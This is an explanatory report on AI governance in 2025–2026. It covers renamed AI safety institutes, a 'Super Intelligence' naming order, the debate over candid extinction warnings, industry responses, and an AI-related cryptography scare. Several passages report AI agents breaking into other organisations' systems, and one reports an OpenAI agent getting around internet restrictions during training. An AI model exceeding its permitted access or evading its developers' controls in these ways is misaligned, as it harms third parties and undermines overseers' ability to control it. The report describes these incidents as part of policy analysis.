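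British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but kept its leaders and gave it no new legal powers. Its work changed somewhat. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and they added a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute's founding paper had included bias as a possible subject, so this is one of the clearer cases of an institution narrowing its work to severe risks. The institute continued to study loss of control, though someone judging by the new name alone would probably have expected it to stop. In November 2026 its directors gave the prime minister their starkest warning on the subject.

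The American institute's first new name changed even less. Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but its main role appeared to be "more or less the same", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It also remained the industry's main contact in government. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the centre says it measures "demonstrable risks", a focus that suits cyberattacks better than dangers nobody has yet been able to demonstrate. In May 2026 the centre added testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI under the same name.

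A related group of outside organisations also dropped "safety" from its name in 2026, becoming the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Officials changed its scope and asked its roughly 280 members to sign an amendment. One of its six task groups still covers bias and another covers chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium had never published records of its meetings or results, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new scope changed its work.

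A researcher can learn far more about what happened to the American centre from its reporting lines and publications page than from its three names. By October 2026 it had its third, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its independence had begun to shrink under the previous one. About six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. The White House now planned to bring three of the centre's senior staff over to report to them. Critics told the Associated Press that this could lead officials to alter or mute test results that the industry disliked, while others thought the centre might gain influence and perhaps money. The centre had also stopped publishing its assessments months before it took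 the new name.

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give the centre a legal basis, which would matter more than any of the new names. The House science committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### "Super intelligence"

The centre's latest name comes from an official campaign to rename AI. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". A week later he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead, in everything from websites to policy documents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The White House said the new term better conveyed what current systems can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* attributes the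 order to the public's growing dislike of AI.

The order did not change the legal definition. "Super Intelligence" covers everything the existing statute defines as artificial intelligence, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This would include a program that recommends films. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. Agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts.

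For most agencies, the order has mainly created editing work. The day after the order, NIST edited *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page it had first published nine years earlier. Dinner's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) reports that senior NASA officials pushed staff to speed up changes to the agency's communications and digital systems, which worried some employees. The Pentagon renamed its AI office on 13 November and gave it a new logo and web address, but said existing programmes would "continue uninterrupted". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) adds that the Marine Corps adopted the term without changing its rules on security, privacy or responsible use.

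Trump wants the term "super intelligence" to spread beyond the government. In October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. In late November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and that companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

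Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that "superintelligence" was already a technical term. Campaigners such as ControlAI use it for AI far more capable than people, and Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence in this sense. A voter who has learned the official meaning could reasonably think the two lawmakers want to ban every chatbot, including the one on the government's website. The legal problem is small because they can define the word in a bill. It will be harder to explain the bill to that voter, or to write a poll question about superintelligence that everyone understands in the same way.

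## Whether candid warnings help or hinder good policy

People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone disagree sharply about how to persuade lawmakers to stop companies from building it. Some think campaigners should begin a meeting by saying what they expect. Others think campaigners should start with a risk that is easier to accept, such as deepfakes or bioterrorism, and hope to work up to extinction.

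### The case for candour

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for plain speaking in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks listeners copy a speaker's attitude to her own beliefs, so they are more likely to take seriously the idea that AI could kill everyone if she treats it as a serious and obvious danger than if she seems ashamed of believing it.

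Soares's main example is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

The guests had clearly underestimated him. But he held his view before anyone at the table spoke, so he can't have got it from a confident speaker. One commenter on the essay objected that the story is evidence about which beliefs officials accept, but little evidence about how to express them. Another warned against treating a claim as obvious when the audience finds it contentious, because listeners may feel that the speaker takes them for idiots. Soares agreed and said he didn't want anyone to pretend.

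He also cites the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is impressive for a book with such a title, but most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately wouldn't do so in public. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. His response suggests that officials can consider precautions without being as sure of the danger as the people proposing them.

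Some commenters doubted that timidity was the main obstacle. One thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that blunt speakers deserved some credit for the change since. Another commenter, who put the risk nearer 25% than 90%, said he couldn't honestly call for AI development to simply stop, because a badly designed halt might make things worse.

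Soares also claims that people who soften their warnings get a weaker law, or none. He had advised the drafters of California's Senate Bill 1047 to write openly about extinction and include stronger measures. They didn't, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Soares noticed that Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance then talked about AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a gift to established companies. He thinks they never understood that some of the bill's supporters feared for everyone's lives, because people with that fear would hardly settle for measures like the annual reports in the bill. His account understates the bill's strength, since it also included a shutdown requirement.

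A friend of Soares who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares admits that the veto fits both views. Newsom signed the milder Senate Bill 53 a year later, which supports the friend's view of what could pass. But that law wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, which lends Soares some support. One commenter asked who a tougher bill would have won over, since the companies and investors already opposed would have found it easier to attack. Soares recalled expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the debate, though he said this might be hindsight. A frank warning doesn't guarantee a strong law, since Sunak described the dangers to the public in 2023 but declined to rush into regulation.

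*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page Soares wrote with Yudkowsky for the book's website, also argues that campaigners may not have years to start with familiar problems and build up gradually to the risk of extinction. The heads of AI companies say that AI could outperform human AI researchers within one to four years, and nobody knows that they are wrong. It adds that solving the familiar problems wouldn't remove the risk of extinction, since a law against deepfakes, for example, does nothing about superintelligence.

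He grants that some remedies, such as incident reporting, overlap. A campaigner has a much stronger reason to mention extinction if she wants an international halt to AI development, because no milder concern would justify one.

The remaining argument is about trust. Soares thinks people are good at spotting dishonesty, so arguments a speaker privately considers secondary will sound slightly wrong, and listeners will decide that she is confused or hiding something. Laboratory evidence suggests that people are poor at detecting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 research reports in 2006 and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In politics, though, concealment remains risky because an official or a journalist can usually find out what an adviser really thinks by reading what she has published.

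Advocates who choose a milder subject aren't always hiding their motives. As one commenter pointed out, many people in Washington really are worried about AI and bioweapons. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they hope campaigns about jobs and children will also reduce catastrophic risk, so their opponents have little to expose.

### The case for restraint

In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, worried that that year's warnings about AI had succeeded too soon. He thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. If so, people in 2028 would have seen plenty of benefits and some familiar harms, but no catastrophe. The politicians who had spoken up would look silly just as the real danger was approaching, and they would be harder to persuade again. He compared this with the reputation of *The Limits to Growth*, a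 1972 book about running out of natural resources that many people remember as a failed prophecy.

He wanted campaigners to say plainly that they didn't know when dangerous systems would arrive, that it might well take more than a decade, and that the work had to start early because there was so much to do. He also urged them to cooperate with people who study AI's present harms, who might turn out to look right.

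Some readers replied that AI would be so impressive by the 2030s that nobody would call the early warnings hysterical, and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that this was plausible or even likely. Another reader expected the benefits to make people complacent. Events so far mostly support the first reply, since agents that broke into other organisations' systems made the fears of 2023 look less eccentric. But people keep setting new deadlines. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. Opponents will probably quote this as a forecast of when disaster would strike if 2028 begins without one, even though it was a deadline for action.

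Listeners can also mistake an expression of uncertainty for a forecast. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Most people hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Their alarm is reasonable if a researcher means 10%, but it becomes a problem if she means only that she has no idea.

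Fear may also push governments in the wrong direction. An official who hears that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that his country should build it first. Soares describes an interview in which Vance, who had just read *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress, was unsure whether the United States could pause. Vance worried that China wouldn't, and that Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign, but Soares was pleased that Vance was discussing the real danger. They may both have been right, because Vance seems to have taken the danger seriously and seen it as a reason to keep developing AI. But rivalry with China already dominated the national commission's 2021 report, so such warnings didn't start it.

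Frightened legislators can write bad laws. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001 and later restricted some of the surveillance it had allowed. But a candid warning given early at least leaves legislators time to draft a law, whereas they will write it in the same kind of hurry if campaigners play down the danger until a disaster happens.

A quieter adviser may keep access that a public critic would lose. Ministers tell her things, companies let her test their models, and she can influence a decision before anyone announces it. Soares's experience supports part of this, since politicians told him things at dinner that they wouldn't repeat in public. However, an adviser can be frank in private, and she gains little from her access if she keeps it by never mentioning her main worry. Public frankness doesn't always lead to exclusion, either. In September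 2026 Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Axios quotes him as expecting a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without better ways of aligning it with human aims, and saying that "most people could die" as a result. An unknown campaigner might not get a second meeting after saying the same thing.

### Candour, alarm and certainty

Many of these objections are to alarm or certainty rather than to candour. Candour concerns what a speaker discloses, including her doubts, while alarm is a matter of tone and urgency. An official who tells everyone to act at once without explaining why is alarming but not very candid. A scientist who calmly puts the risk at 5% is candid and may alarm nobody. Soares makes part of this distinction in a footnote to MIRI's essay, where he explains that by cowardice he means the content of a message, not its tone,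 and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash.

Certainty should cost a speaker far more credibility than candour if nothing happens. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster is right and that the true chance of a catastrophe within ten years is only 1%. Ten quiet years pass. The probability that the forecaster was right should then be

$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p)+0.99}$$

where $p$ is the chance of catastrophe that the forecaster gave. For someone who said 10%, it falls only from 50% to about 48%. For someone who said 90%, it falls to about 9%. Real listeners may be much less forgiving of the first forecaster, and this is why Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted campaigners to stress how little they knew about timing.

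Someone who believes catastrophe is 90% likely can't candidly give a lower number, but she can separate what she is sure of from what she isn't. Soares suggests something similar for people stuck between 25% and 90%. In his view, they forget to mention that they consider the AI race reckless at either figure.

### What followed the warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in the week of 5 to 11 September and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity in Anthropic had vested. His post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

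Others had already given similar odds. Hinton had estimated 10–20%, Elon Musk up to 20%, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The public had largely ignored such estimates for years, so candour alone can't explain the reaction. The messenger may also have mattered, because he had given up a valuable job, as Hinton did in 2023. People found it easier to accuse Hubinger of marketing because his employer was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The summer's incidents may have contributed too, since they had given readers a recent example of AI agents doing things nobody had told them to do.

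Insiders had spoken out before those incidents, with less effect. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They mentioned human extinction among the risks, but their demands were specific. They wanted companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously and not to punish those who went public. The whistleblower protections in California's 2025 law resemble some of what they asked for. Many other people favoured such protections, so the resemblance is only modest evidence that the letter helped.

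In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whatever others did. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

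Amodei's essay came days after Coxon's post, but the companies had begun to slow some of their work earlier. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments. Both had found by then that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Coxon may have influenced when Amodei published and how bluntly he wrote, but the incidents better explain why the companies changed what they did. Amodei also had a commercial reason to want coordination, since a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

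On 23 September, Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council about the dangers of their own technology, the Associated Press reported. Few warnings have had such a prominent setting, but the council was a poor place to seek limits on the leading AI powers because the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

By 14 September, President Trump had already rejected guardrails on AI and said the only one needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 26 September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he signed a voluntary accord with six companies that included outside audits.

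Amodei had asked for outside evaluators 17 days before the accord, but Illinois had also chosen audits, so the accord's resemblance to his request is weak evidence that he influenced it. The incidents also continued during those 17 days. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the company's internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI then paused much of the work on its most capable models. A president who wanted to reassure the public would have had enough reason to sign some agreement even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

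The September warnings can't have prompted one official response, the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies. The investigation became public at the end of that month, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Without that report, an observer could easily have credited Coxon for the investigation.

Events in Washington that month gave little support to either side of the argument about candour. Frank warnings reached an enormous audience but didn't produce a halt or a binding federal rule. They didn't produce a panicked law either, since the president's main response was voluntary. They may have hardened Trump's opposition to slowing down, but he had held that position long before September.

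In late November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a warning with even less of a proposal. He wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. He asked the industry to take "meaningfully different actions from the 'default path'", but didn't specify them. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained to his followers that Wang hadn't suggested that Meta slow down or that the government step in. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari quickly proposed their own remedies, including a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders already had a bill. If an executive gives a warning without proposing a remedy, someone else may therefore propose one, perhaps one he would oppose.

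### The cryptography warning

On 2 December 2026, American security agencies told people what to do but withheld most of the reason, which was nearly the opposite of what Wang had done.

Rumours had been spreading for more than a week. On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were withholding a major discovery about cryptography, a comment he later struck through. By 28 November people on social media were claiming that an AI company had cracked 2048-bit RSA encryption, which protects much of online banking. RSA is secure because nobody knows a fast way to split a very large number into the two primes that multiply to make it. Musk said he had heard the claim "from a few people". The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that Germany's cybersecurity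 agency began examining the claim.

The companies said nothing. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the resulting situation "a clown show", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). Metz notes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose by 15% while the rumours circulated. The rise helps explain why people suspect AI companies of profiting from alarm, though it doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the rumours.

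On the evening of 30 November Anthropic reported that unreleased Claude models had discovered a new way to attack lattice problems, the mathematics behind two "post-quantum" standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. The finding had nothing to do with RSA. The new method is faster than older ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. In a made-up example, an old attack on a key of size $n$ might take $2^{n}$ steps and a new one $2^{0.9n+200}$. The new attack is faster when $n$ exceeds 2,000, but at $n = 1{,}000$ it is $2^{100}$ times slower.

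Anthropic's announcement was candid without being very alarming. The company said the results had no practical consequences for current security but lowered its long-term confidence in the "structured" lattices both standards use. It also said three other papers had raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces most of the text. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports that outside cryptographers who reviewed the work called the attack's scale "galactic" and said it needed far more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical.

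Two days later the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They didn't name the cryptography or give a timetable or technical requirements, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes. On the same day the NSA separately told operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, and called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

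Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two AI developers in supporting the move. In a two-sentence text, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both published as *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, the companies ask organisations to adopt the government's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. They don't mention the discoveries.

Readers who had followed the news could easily have been confused, because the government was urging everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards quickly when the only published discovery had slightly weakened confidence in them. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research. The NSA referred to several companies and left the lattice standards unchanged, so it may have had something else in mind. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government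 encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still switch quickly.

The agencies had good reasons for secrecy. Details could help attackers, and if an agency denies every false rumour, people will take its silence about the next one as confirmation. Secrecy also did less harm here than it would in a warning about extinction, because the remedy, post-quantum cryptography, already existed and was worth adopting whatever the companies had found. Foreign spies are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. In June Trump had ordered agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for digital signatures.

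The missing information still mattered to anyone planning the work. A bank's security chief learned that she should go faster, but not whether to finish in months or years, or which systems to change first. One useful clue was in the NSA's guidance, which suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that couldn't yet be upgraded. The agency would hardly have suggested this if it believed that RSA in general had been broken. The agencies could have put that reassurance in the joint statement, where the people frightened by the rumours might have seen it. They could also have included a date for the next update and an explanation of why they were withholding the rest.
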